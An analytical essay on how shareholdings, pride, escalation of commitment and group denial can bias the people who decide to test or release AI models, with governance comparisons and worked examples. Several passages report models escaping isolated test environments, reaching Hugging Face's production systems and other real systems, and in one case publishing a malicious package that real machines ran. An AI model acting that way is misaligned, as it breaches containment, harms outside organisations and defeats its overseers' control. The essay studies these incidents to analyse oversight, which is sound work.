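# Conflicts of interest and motivated reasoning in decisions to test or release AI systems

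## Who decides that an AI system is ready, and why that is a problem

A handful of companies build the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they mostly decide for themselves when a new model is safe enough to test, use and sell. The people who decide have often spent years building such models or managing those who do. Many hold shares in the company, and they lose money and standing if a launch is late or cancelled. They have a conflict of interest because they have a duty to judge fairly but stand to gain or lose from what they decide.

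OpenAI itself decided that its model GPT-4 was ready for release in March 2023. *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up*, a Federation of American Scientists analysis from that spring, said that leading laboratories were free, "for the most part", to decide on their own whether such a system was safe. OpenAI had brought in more than 50 outside experts to probe the model. One outside group, the Alignment Research Center, called the testing so far insufficient, but OpenAI could still decide how much weight to give that judgment. In September 2026 the executives of six technology companies signed a White House document listing voluntary safety steps, including working with an outside auditor or evaluator. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the document signalled that there would be no government regulation for now.

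### From training run to general release

A company decides whether an AI system is ready several times, first when it starts a training run, in which engineers adjust a model on data and tasks until it performs better. Research leads usually start these runs. They also start test runs, in which the model attempts difficult or dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer system, inside an environment that is supposed to have no connection to the outside world. Starting either kind of run can become a safety decision long before anyone plans a launch. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of one kind on hold and paused internal work on Astra, then an unreleased model, until that work met stricter security controls.

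The next stage is internal deployment, in which staff use the model for their own work, such as writing code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this as a separate stage between research and external deployment. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, extended its safety reviews in 2025 to large internal rollouts of models above certain capability thresholds. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, can publish its analysis after internal use has begun. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires it to do so within 30 days of determining that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly.

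In a limited release, chosen customers or vetted professionals get the model before everyone else. Product leads usually organise this release and propose the date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists gradual rollout to wider groups of users, with monitoring for abuse, as a possible safeguard. General release then opens the model to anyone who signs up. For models with dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind (2025) requires a safety case before general release. This is a written argument, which others can assess, that the company has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. A governance body inside the company must approve the safety case.

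Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have published who does what before a release. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves new models. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final decision.

| Company | Who prepares and reviews the evidence | Who decides | What the directors do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Staff write reports; a Safety Advisory Group reviews them and makes a recommendation | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it |
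| Anthropic | In-house experts draft a Risk Report and collect comments on it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | The board receives the report after approval, and in one situation must approve it too |
| Google | Teams test the model; experts review the launch | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Some directors sit on a council that advises on long-term risks |

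The reviewers are seldom independent of the people who want the launch. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the company's Safety Advisory Group. According to OpenAI's announcement that the directors' committee would become independent, the leadership also briefs that committee on safety evaluations for major releases, so the directors hear about the evidence from the people whose decision they oversee. Google DeepMind's chief operating officer co-chairs the internal council that evaluates the company's research and projects, according to its *Responsibility & Safety*. In its analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk found that the company's April 2026 rules still relied on internal judgement, with limited accountability to anyone outside.

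Outsiders also cannot always tell who does the work behind these titles. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The people who decide whether a system is ready work from documents. At OpenAI, a Capabilities Report contains the results of automated tests. The company chooses in advance what score on each test would suggest a dangerous level of ability. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works and what risk remains. Anthropic's Risk Report appears every three to six months and covers several models at once. In it, the company must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Meanwhile, staff draft the system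 card, which the developer publishes with a model to report its tests and risk judgements.

All of these papers describe decisions that depend partly on judgment. OpenAI's reviewers combine the scores with what the company calls "holistic judgment". Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When a decision depends more on judgment, it matters more who makes it and what they want.

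### Conflict of interest, motivated reasoning, error and deception

A reviewer who owns shares in the company has a conflict of interest even if her judgement is perfect. Under Anthropic's policy, neither an organisation that reviews its Risk Reports from outside nor the individuals involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may have no family, romantic or household ties to anyone there. The policy applies this test only to outsiders. Hardly anybody inside Anthropic could pass it, since the company pays their salaries.

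A reviewer engages in motivated reasoning when she weighs the evidence in a way that favours the conclusion she wants, usually without noticing. Psychologists have studied this habit in many experiments. It differs from honest error, where she gets a fact or an inference wrong but not because she wants a particular answer, and from deliberate deception, where she knows the truth and tells her readers something else.

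In a hypothetical case, a company commits in writing to release a model, Heron, only if it solves fewer than 20 of 50 hacking tasks. Heron solves 17, but the test software crashes halfway through six of the other 33 tasks and records each crash as a failure. The release requires the signature of a reviewer, Dana.

Dana can have a conflict of interest without engaging in motivated reasoning. Suppose her shares will rise at launch, but she notices the crashes, orders a rerun of the six tasks, watches Heron solve two of them, reports 19 out of 50 and signs. She has judged well, and the shares did not cause the clearance. They are still a reason for somebody to check it, because her signature would look the same if she had judged badly.

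If she reasons from what she wants, she sees the crashes and sincerely concludes that Heron would probably have failed those tasks anyway. But if Heron had solved 21 tasks and a few of the successes had looked odd, she would have ordered a rerun that afternoon.

In a case of honest error, Dana owns no shares and doesn't care about the launch date. The summary she receives shows only passes and failures, so she never learns that the software crashed, and she signs off on a result of 17 out of 50.

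In a case of deception, Dana knows that tasks crashed and that a rerun would delay the launch, but writes that all 50 tasks ran to completion.

In every version of the case, the chief executive reads that Heron scored under 20, which happens to be right, since a rerun gives 19. But if Heron could have solved five of the six tasks that crashed, the score would have been 22, and only the Dana who ordered the rerun would have found out. In the other versions, the company would have released a model over its own limit, and an investigator with only the signed form could not tell whether Dana had lied, fooled herself or read a bad summary. Each calls for a different remedy. The threat of punishment may stop a liar, but it does little to stop a reviewer who believes what she signs. A better summary would have helped the Dana who made an honest mistake, but not the Dana with a motive, who already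 had the crashes in front of her.

Honest error can be hard to tell from motivated reasoning in real cases. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed a year under the first version of its policy and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out makes a model look less capable and therefore safer. Anthropic had disclosed the gap in its internal report, which is evidence against deception, and it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. This looks like honest error, but nobody outside the company can know whether somebody would have caught the omission sooner if it had made the model look more dangerous.

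### Two mistakes, and who pays for them

Someone who judges whether an AI system is ready can either decide that it is safe enough when it is not (a false clearance) or hold it back when it is safe enough (a needless delay).

A delay affects the developer immediately. When OpenAI tightened its requirements in August 2026, its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said that people would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs met the new standard, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Such a delay leaves staff idle and lets competitors gain ground, whether or not the caution was necessary.

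Wrongly clearing an AI system for testing or release can harm people who never heard of the decision. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an opinion column, recounts how Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026 and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations it managed to contact had noticed nothing until then. In one case a model published a malicious package on a public software registry, and real machines downloaded and ran it. Somebody had judged those tests safe to run, and the affected organisations had no say in whether they went ahead. The cause looks like error rather than motive, since Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, traced its customers' disclosures to a single underlying issue in one scenario.

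The split is not complete. An incident also costs the developer money and reputation, and a delay also costs the users who would have benefited. Still, an uneven split is enough to produce bad decisions even when everyone reads the evidence correctly. Let *p* be the probability that a system is unsafe, *H* the harm from releasing it if it is unsafe, and *D* the cost of holding it back if it is safe. Counting everybody's losses, release makes sense when

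*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *D*.

A developer that counts only its own losses replaces the harm, *H*, and the cost of delay, *D*, with its own share of each. In an invented example, the harm is 1 billion dollars and the delay costs 10 million. Counting everybody's losses, the company should release only if the probability that the system is unsafe is below about 1%. If the developer bears 90% of the cost of delay and 10% of the harm, it will release at any probability up to about 8%, even if it reads the test results correctly.

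Anthropic argues that delay can also be dangerous to outsiders. If one developer pauses while others carry on, the company writes, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research. That may be true, and it would make *D* larger than it looks. But the same argument would also appeal to a company in a hurry. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem. When a comparison with the risks from other developers plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve the Risk Report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the board, must also approve it.

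### What the builders know

The developers of an AI system have a serious claim to decide whether it is ready, because nobody else knows it as well. They have the training data, the earlier versions and the records of internal use. Some important tests are impossible without their help. For example, OpenAI's framework calls for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, because testing the public version could understate what a determined attacker would get out of it. Developers can also do much more than an outsider who arrives a week before launch. They can test during training and fix what they find, which Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* gives as a reason for in-house evaluation.

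The claim that builders know their own systems best is strong on the facts but has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Builders face this difficulty too. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of an isolated evaluation through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The people who knew those models best had been wrong about whether the test would stay contained, and Business Today reported that the incident made OpenAI realise its safety assumptions had not been strong enough.

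Superior knowledge of a system is a much weaker reason to let its developer decide how much risk is acceptable than to let it estimate that risk. An engineer may know better than anyone how likely a model is to help a criminal, but that does not tell her how much of this risk other people should have to accept. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology advises developers to weigh the consequences of failure before going ahead, but the Federation of American Scientists noted that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so each company sets its own.

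The people who build an AI system have the best evidence about whether it is ready, but they also have the most to lose from a delay. The difficulty is using what they know without relying on their verdict. Some developers have begun to let embedded evaluators, outsiders with almost as much access as employees, examine the evidence themselves. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November 2026 fall short of that access. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to determine whether a developer's safety argument is adequate, but its policy currently leaves that decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer.

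## How attachment, pride and fear of being wrong distort judgement

A reviewer who wants an AI system to pass its tests can convince herself that it has passed only if she finds reasons that would persuade a neutral colleague. The psychologist Ziva Kunda made this limit central to her account of motivated reasoning in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990).

According to Kunda, a person who wants to reach a particular conclusion searches her memory for facts and rules that support it, and may combine them into new beliefs. She draws the conclusion only if she finds enough to justify it, and will often give it up when faced with a strong argument against it. But she doesn't notice that she has consulted only part of what she knows, or that she might have justified the opposite conclusion if she had wanted to. In Kunda's example, people who want to believe that they will succeed academically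 may remember more of their successes than their failures, and work out theories about why their personality suits academic work.

People reason differently when they only want to be right. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to defend their judgments relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that this happened only if people knew they would have to defend their judgments before they saw the evidence. But nobody in these experiments had a reason to prefer one answer, and Kunda pointed out that they did not show what happens when someone wants both to be accurate and to reach a particular result. Most people who review their own company's AI system have both motives.

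If Kunda is right, people's wishes should affect their judgement most when the evidence is open to interpretation. Dana could explain away the crashes in Heron's test because the score was under the limit and nobody knew how the crashed tasks would have ended. If Heron had solved 40 of the 50 tasks, she could not have explained the result away like this. This is an inference from Kunda's account, not a finding about AI companies, but it implies that a reviewer's motives matter more when a result is close to the limit and when the company relies on overall judgement rather than a number.

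### Checking bad news harder than good

Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) gave people a saliva test that supposedly detected a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They told some people that the test strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and told the others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, which was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, in a retelling that appears in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, says that people hoping for green waited "a lot longer" before accepting the result.

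In another study, Ditto and Lopez asked people to judge a student's intelligence from information on cards, which they turned over one at a time until they had made up their minds. The information was damning. People who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something good, while people who disliked him stopped after a few.

The bias in these studies came from when people stopped looking, and did not require them to misread a strip or a card. In an AI company, similar asymmetric scrutiny could mean rerunning a test after an alarm but not after a pass. Even if the team runs each test honestly and has a sensible reason for each rerun, the effect can be large. Suppose a test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and misses the other 20%. If the team reruns the test after every alarm and also clears any model that passes the second time, it will clear 36% of dangerous models,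 assuming the two runs are independent.

The later paper *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* suggests that an incentive to be accurate doesn't remove the habit. Its participants had such an incentive but still collected less evidence before reaching a desirable conclusion than an undesirable one. The researchers modelled each judgement as a running tally of evidence that starts somewhere between two conclusions and moves until it reaches one of them. In this model, participants' tallies started closer to the conclusion they wanted and moved towards it faster. A reviewer with both biases would start out thinking that her AI model was probably safe, then give too much weight to each reassuring result.

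People also respond too little to bad news they have already received. *Groupthink* (2013), by the economist Roland Bénabou, describes two experiments in which people received several rounds of accurate information about how their IQ ranked against others'. The researchers compared each person's change in belief with Bayes' rule, the formula for how much new evidence should change a belief. In Eil and Rao's experiment, people changed their beliefs too little after bad news and by about the right amount after good news. Möbius and colleagues found that people changed their beliefs too little in both cases, but especially after bad news. In both experiments, a significant fraction of people paid at the end to avoid learning their exact score.

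Davies and Roy-Stang (2025) suggest that AI developers might ignore signs that a project is less safe than they expected, an example of avoiding bad news that they call the ostrich effect. Their paper reviews existing research on human biases and presents no new data, and they call for field research inside AI organisations.

### Pride in one's own work

In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) found that people valued IKEA boxes, origami and Lego sets more when they had made them themselves. In the box study, 52 participants either received a finished box or assembled one, then said how much they would pay for it. According to Coglode's *We’ll pay disproportionately more for something we’ve helped create*, those who had built their boxes would pay 63% more. Info Nexus' *The IKEA Effect* gives the average bids as 78 cents from builders and 48 cents from the others.

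NeoAcademic's *Unfolding the IKEA Effect* (2011) points out that the builders couldn't customise their boxes, so they were not paying for something that suited them better. Mochon, Norton and Ariely later linked the extra value to a feeling of competence, which is close to what most people would call pride.

Two other results from the original studies seem more relevant to AI than the bids. Norton and colleagues found that people valued their amateur creations about as highly as experts' creations, and expected others to agree. The effect faded when people failed to finish the task, or built something and then destroyed it. If the same is true of AI developers, a team will be most attached to a model once it is finished and working, which is when somebody has to decide whether to release it. The team will also expect an outside reviewer to share its high opinion, and may conclude from a bad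 review that the reviewer misunderstood the model.

Experiments with boxes and origami are limited evidence about AI systems. NeoAcademic notes that all the items were simple and questions whether the effect would also hold for something like software. It's also unclear which way pride would bias a safety review. An engineer who is proud of her model's capabilities might overestimate its ability to write malicious code, and so judge it more dangerous. If she is proud of the safeguards she built, she might overestimate how well they work, which is the greater worry for a release decision.

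### Money, and choices already made

A financial stake can change what people sincerely predict. In an experiment by Mayraz that Bénabou describes, people took the role of a buyer or seller at a future price, then predicted that price. They had an incentive to predict accurately, but their forecasts varied with whether they stood to gain from a high or low price. Similarly, if one person at an AI company owns shares that will rise at launch and another doesn't, they could disagree about the same test report without either of them lying.

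A person who chose a project has another reason to defend it, because if it fails she must admit that she chose badly as well as lose what she invested. Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action because one chose it. For example, a research lead at an AI company who had argued for an expensive training run might respond to a worrying safety test by asking for another month of training to fix the problem, while a colleague who had inherited the project would recommend stopping. This is a prediction about AI companies, but people in finance do seem to hold on to their own judgements after bad results.

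Choi and Lou studied a large panel of mutual fund managers, who try to beat the market by picking shares. They measured a manager's confidence by how far his own trades moved his fund away from the market index. Managers backed their own judgement more strongly after a good year but did not measurably pull back after a bad one. According to Bénabou, the added confidence also hurt their results, because good past returns predicted worse performance later.

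Cheng and colleagues studied how managers who worked on mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 financial crisis bought and sold their own homes. These managers were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than real estate lawyers or analysts who covered other industries, and they were slower to sell when prices fell. They were risking their own money, which suggests they believed in the market and were not just selling it to other people.

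Neither study isolates escalation, which would require comparing people who made a failing choice with people who inherited it. The mortgage managers may have entered that business because they were already optimistic about house prices. The studies show that expertise and money at risk do not reliably make people give up a mistaken belief, but they don't show that people kept the belief because they had made the original choice.

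Competition may make this worse. Drawing on research into financial trading, Davies and Roy-Stang write that people overestimate their control over events more in stressful and competitive settings. They suggest that AI developers racing to release a product may overestimate how predictable their systems are, and so test them too little. They also write that people cannot be trusted to "pull the plug" on their own projects when those projects look obviously unsafe to outsiders. They may well be right, but they cite no study of AI developers who had to make that choice.

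### Why people miss their own bias

If Kunda is right, asking reviewers whether their interests have affected their judgement will reveal little, because motivated reasoners believe they have looked for the facts and found them.

People also seem to think that others are easier to influence than they are themselves. For example, people are more likely to believe a statement after hearing it several times. Research cited by Davies and Roy-Stang found that people underestimate this effect, and underestimate it more for themselves than for others. This is only indirect evidence about motivated reasoning, because repetition is not a motive. Still, it suggests how a safety team could attribute a rival's decision to rush out a model to commercial interests, but attribute its own similar decision to the test results.

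Scientific training doesn't prevent motivated reasoning. In an interview for *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan says some researchers have found expert scientists judging evidence by whether it supported the conclusions they wanted. He adds that people who see motivated reasoning only in those who disagree with them may be engaging in it themselves.

### How denial spreads through a group

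The self-deception described so far is individual. Bénabou built a mathematical model of how colleagues affect one another when they all receive the same bad news. No one in the model has private information, so they are not following a colleague who might know better.

Several people work on a joint project. Early on, they all receive news about it, which is good with probability *q* and otherwise bad. Each person then decides whether to keep working on it. The project is worth θH if the news was good and θL, which can be negative, if it was bad. A share α of each person's payoff depends on her own effort and the rest, 1 − α, on her colleagues' efforts.

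People in the model care about how the project turns out, but they also enjoy looking forward to success and dread failure. Someone who receives bad news can accept it and stop working, or she can persuade herself that the news was good, which feels better for now, and carry on with a project she should have dropped.

Her choice depends on what her colleagues do. Suppose that carrying on after bad news would do harm, so that θL is negative. If her colleagues face the facts, they will stop, and the bad news means little more to her than a cancelled project, but if they are in denial, they will carry on and she will share the losses. Their denial makes the truth more frightening, which gives her a stronger reason to avoid it. Bénabou calls this the Mutually Assured Delusion principle. If carrying on would still do some good, so that θL is positive, her colleagues' optimism instead makes the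 bad news easier to bear, and she is more willing to accept it.

The central condition of the model is

(1 − *q*) × (θH − θL) < (1 − α) × (−θL).

The right side is the loss that each person suffers after bad news because her colleagues are in denial. The left side is the attraction of believing in a good project instead of a bad one, which exists however her colleagues behave. When the right side is larger and members' hopes and fears are neither too weak nor too strong, the same group can settle into either realism or denial, because each person does best to do what everyone else is doing.

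In an invented example, the project is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad news, good news has a probability of 90%, and half of each person's payoff depends on her colleagues. The left side is then 2 and the right side is 5, so the condition holds. The example also assumes that a person's own effort reduces her payoff by 1, that hope and dread count half as much as the outcome itself, that nobody discounts the future, and that denial has no drawback apart from the mistakes it causes. After bad news, choosing denial would leave a person 1 unit worse off if her colleagues were realistic, but half a unit better off if they were in denial. If only a tenth of her payoff depended on her colleagues, the right side would fall to 1, and realism and denial would no longer both be habits the group could settle into.

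Bénabou extends the model to organisations with a hierarchy. A manager's mistakes can put her staff out of work, while their mistakes usually do her much less harm, so the staff tend to adopt her attitude to bad news more than she adopts theirs. He also finds that a group would benefit from promising in advance to protect people who bring bad news, even though it may not want to listen to them later.

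According to Bénabou, collective denial is most likely in projects that involve new and complex technology, usually make a profit and have a small chance of ending in disaster. It is also more likely where people cannot easily leave because their skills, pensions or reputations depend on the project. Much of this seems to fit a company that builds advanced AI. A reviewer there who suspects that a model is dangerous, but expects the leadership to release it anyway, would have little reason to make sure, because confirming the danger would do little except fill them with dread.

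The model fits imperfectly because θL measures what the project is worth to the people working on it, not to the public, and much of the harm from an AI system can fall on outsiders. If releasing the system after bad news would still benefit the company's staff, θL would be positive for them and denial would not spread in this way. But then they wouldn't need to deceive themselves to favour the release. The model applies best to disasters that would also ruin the company.

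There is little evidence for the model. Bénabou wrote in 2013 that there was no formal study of motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market, and he relied on case studies and official inquiries, including those into the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*. He notes that employees of the energy company Enron had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its stock, although they could have sold it at nearly any point before the company collapsed. It's hard to believe that most of them knew the truth and were hiding it, but many may never have received the bad news, whereas in the model everyone does.

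A company can also end up with staff who all share its leader's beliefs without anyone being in denial. Bénabou cites a model by Van den Steen in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already agree with them. A company whose founders think AI can be made safe quickly will probably hire people who think so too.

### Wishes or different starting beliefs?

The most serious objection to this research is that people might reach the conclusions they want for reasons other than wanting them. Kunda describes how critics in the 1970s reinterpreted the existing experiments, arguing that participants found the flattering conclusion more plausible because of what they already believed. Some researchers decided that nobody could settle the question, at least for experiments on how people explain their own successes and failures. Edwards and Smith (1996) wrote that it was widely accepted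 that prior beliefs affect how closely people examine new information.

Sometimes this is the right way to reason. Suppose a test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. One reviewer starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that her model is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, an alarm should raise her estimate to about 17%, while a colleague who started at 50% should go up to 80%. They still disagree after seeing the same alarm, though neither has made a mistake. The first reviewer is also right to think that the alarm was probably false, so she has a good reason to rerun the test. If the model had passed, her estimate would have fallen to about 1.3%, and a rerun might have seemed like a waste of time.

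Under the earlier example's assumptions about harm and delay, the company should release the model only if the chance that it is dangerous is below about 1%. The reviewer's estimate after the first pass is 1.3%, so she should run the test again. A second, independent pass would lower her estimate to about 0.3%. Her prior beliefs justify doubting an alarm more than a pass, but she should still check the pass.

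People can also search for evidence badly when they have nothing at stake. In an experiment by Wason that Davies and Roy-Stang describe, participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had to work out the rule behind them by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers had to go up. Only 21% of the participants stated it correctly. The others tended to settle on a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two, without testing examples that could have proved them wrong. A team that believes its model is safe could make the same mistake by trying only the attacks it expects the model to resist.

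Some experiments are harder to explain without motives, and prior belief is unlikely to account for all of their results. The buyers and sellers in Mayraz's study did not choose their roles because of what they already believed about the price. In the IQ experiments, Bénabou reports, people stopped underreacting to bad news when their rank was random and so no longer reflected their intelligence. If they had simply been bad at using evidence, they should have made the same mistake with random ranks.

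Someone investigating a real AI company has no such comparison, because nobody hands out shares and jobs at random. People who think advanced AI is safe are probably more willing to work on it and to hold stock in the company, so their beliefs may have led them to acquire the stake, rather than the stake shaping their beliefs. It would be very hard to prove that a particular executive cleared a model because of what she stood to gain.

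Some well-known findings about bias have also shrunk or disappeared when other researchers repeated the studies. Davies and Roy-Stang mention an experiment in which 85% of people judged that a woman was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. A replication found that 58% made this mistake. They also note that critics have challenged the idea that willpower runs out with use, and that some studies of how social cues unconsciously influence behaviour did not replicate. None of this research is about motivated reasoning, but it is a reason not to rely much on one small experiment, such as the one with 52 people and their boxes. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) examines three questions about the subject that were still open 35 years after Kunda's paper.

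### The same charge against people who favour caution

Motivated reasoning can also affect people who want to delay a release. A safety researcher may have built her career on warning that AI is dangerous, and a model that turns out to be harmless would make her look wrong. She could accept a worrying test result without question but demand more tests whenever the model passes. Davies and Roy-Stang warn that people may take a few AI failures as proof that the technology is uncontrollable, even if the failures were rare or developers had already corrected them, and that this could lead to unnecessary precautions.

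*Science Denial Across the Political Divide* found that liberals and conservatives were similarly motivated to deny scientific findings that conflicted with their attitudes. This doesn't mean that the two sides of an argument about releasing an AI system are equally biased. Inside a company, the people who want to launch may have far more money at stake than the people who want to wait, and they often have the final say. But someone would have to check whether this is true at a particular company.

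Calling a reviewer biased is also a serious accusation. MacCoun (1998) explains that people make it with such indignation because it implies that a scientist has broken a moral rule by failing to put personal interests aside. Another rule of science he lists is that people should judge a claim by impersonal standards, whoever makes it. By that rule, Dana's shares and the safety researcher's career are both irrelevant to whether Heron is dangerous. The only way to find out how many of the six crashed tasks Heron can solve is to run them again.

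## Listing who stands to gain or lose

A company can list who would profit from its AI system to find out whose judgement somebody else should check, though this won't show whether the system is dangerous. The list should cover one release decision at a time, since the same engineer may have a lot to gain or lose from one launch and nothing from the next.

The list starts with the people who prepare the evidence, review it and make the decision, followed by outsiders who can pressure them. Whoever draws it up compares how each person would fare if the company released the system on time, released it three months late, or released a system that turned out to be unsafe. A person's wealth matters less than how much it would change between these outcomes.

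### Shares and planned share offerings

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares that staff and others have a right to receive, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that price, employees held about $232 billion of equity, an average of roughly $44 million for each of about 5,300 workers, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*.

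Individual stakes vary widely around the average. Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimated that 96% of Anthropic's staff held more than $1 million and about 600 people held more than $100 million. Another firm, Sacra, estimated that roughly 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million, but it counted only vested equity, which people keep if they leave, and assumed a lower valuation. Both firms used models to produce their estimates. If Hill is right, almost anyone at Anthropic who reviews a Claude model has a stake in the company worth more than $1 million.

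Anthropic's seven founders each sold about $280 million of shares in the company's public offering, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, put each founder's fortune at more than $20 billion, so the sales did little to reduce their interest in the share price.

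OpenAI is still private, but its staff can sometimes sell shares too. In August 2026 it completed a deal in which current and former employees could sell about $7 billion of stock at a company valuation of $852 billion, according to the Chinese news report *IPO前再套现* (李). By December OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having lowered both targets after investors showed less interest than it expected. It had also delayed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). A company that is raising money and preparing to list has an extra reason to avoid bad news about its next model.

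The list needs dates as well as amounts. Anthropic let most employees sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and another 35% after it publishes financial results. After that, they must fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, then wait at least 30 days, or 60 in many cases, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The waiting period stops a reviewer from reading an alarming test result and selling the next morning. But she would then bear the loss if the result became public, which may make her less willing to believe it.

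Many employees hold options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. The list should show how much each person would lose if the share price fell, as well as what their options are worth today. Anthropic's staff can buy at an average of $2.91. Suppose a recent hire at another company can buy at $73, and both companies' shares fall from $83 to $79. Someone who can buy at $2.91 and has a paper gain of $1 million would lose about $50,000, while the recent hire with the same gain would lose $400,000.

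Unvested equity gives staff a reason to avoid conflict with their employer. At many technology companies, none of an employee's equity award vests in the first year, then a quarter vests at once, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*. A reviewer in her eleventh month could forfeit the whole award if she lost her job for objecting to a launch. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reported that Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving.

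### What a delay would cost one reviewer

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Dana holds $4 million of equity and expects a delay to Heron to cut the company's value by 5%, which would cost her $200,000. Suppose also that if she cleared Heron and it caused a serious accident, the company would lose 40% of its value, costing her $1.6 million, and the damage to her reputation would cost her another $400,000 in future earnings. The accident would cost her $2 million in total, ten times as much as the delay.

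But she would certainly lose money by waiting, and the accident might never happen. If she thinks the chance of an accident is 2%, she would lose $40,000 on average by releasing Heron, a fifth of what she would lose by waiting. If she counts only her own money, she should release Heron unless the chance of an accident is above 10%. In the earlier invented example, which counted everybody's losses, that limit was about 1%.

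The value of Dana's shares can't fall below zero, so she could lose at most $4.4 million however many people Heron harmed. If she had sold 45% of them before the accident, as Anthropic's staff can after the company's results, she would lose $1.28 million and her limit would rise to about 16%.

The 5% is the least certain number. A short delay might not affect a company's value at all, and Anthropic's shares fell by about 16% between the closes on 19 and 24 November. But Dana's motive depends on what she expects to lose, so whoever draws up the list should ask for her estimate.

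### Bonuses, contracts and promises

A product lead who owns no shares can still have a strong interest in a launch. If he gets a bonus when the model comes out, he loses money by waiting, even when waiting is right. Promotions can have the same effect if managers base them on what people have released. A reviewer who prevents an accident has little evidence of it to show those managers. Researchers may also want to publish a paper describing the model under their own names before a rival publishes.

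Contracts can put pressure on a whole company. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of that is due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI alone about $3.1 billion a month once that company has delivered all the agreed capacity. Anthropic must make many such payments even if a new model is late and brings in no revenue. Still, it could probably afford to delay a model by a few months, even if its managers hated doing so, because it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold shares to the public.

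Investors' contracts can also give people a stake in a release. Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $33 billion, some of which depends on milestones, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment. If one of those milestones were releasing a model, a reviewer's manager would have a much stronger interest in the launch date.

Amazon and Google have conflicting interests in Anthropic's success. Each holds a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price and sells the company computing power, but each also develops competing models. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud providers might favour their own products, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If a Claude launch were delayed, Google could lose money as a shareholder and supplier but gain customers as a rival.

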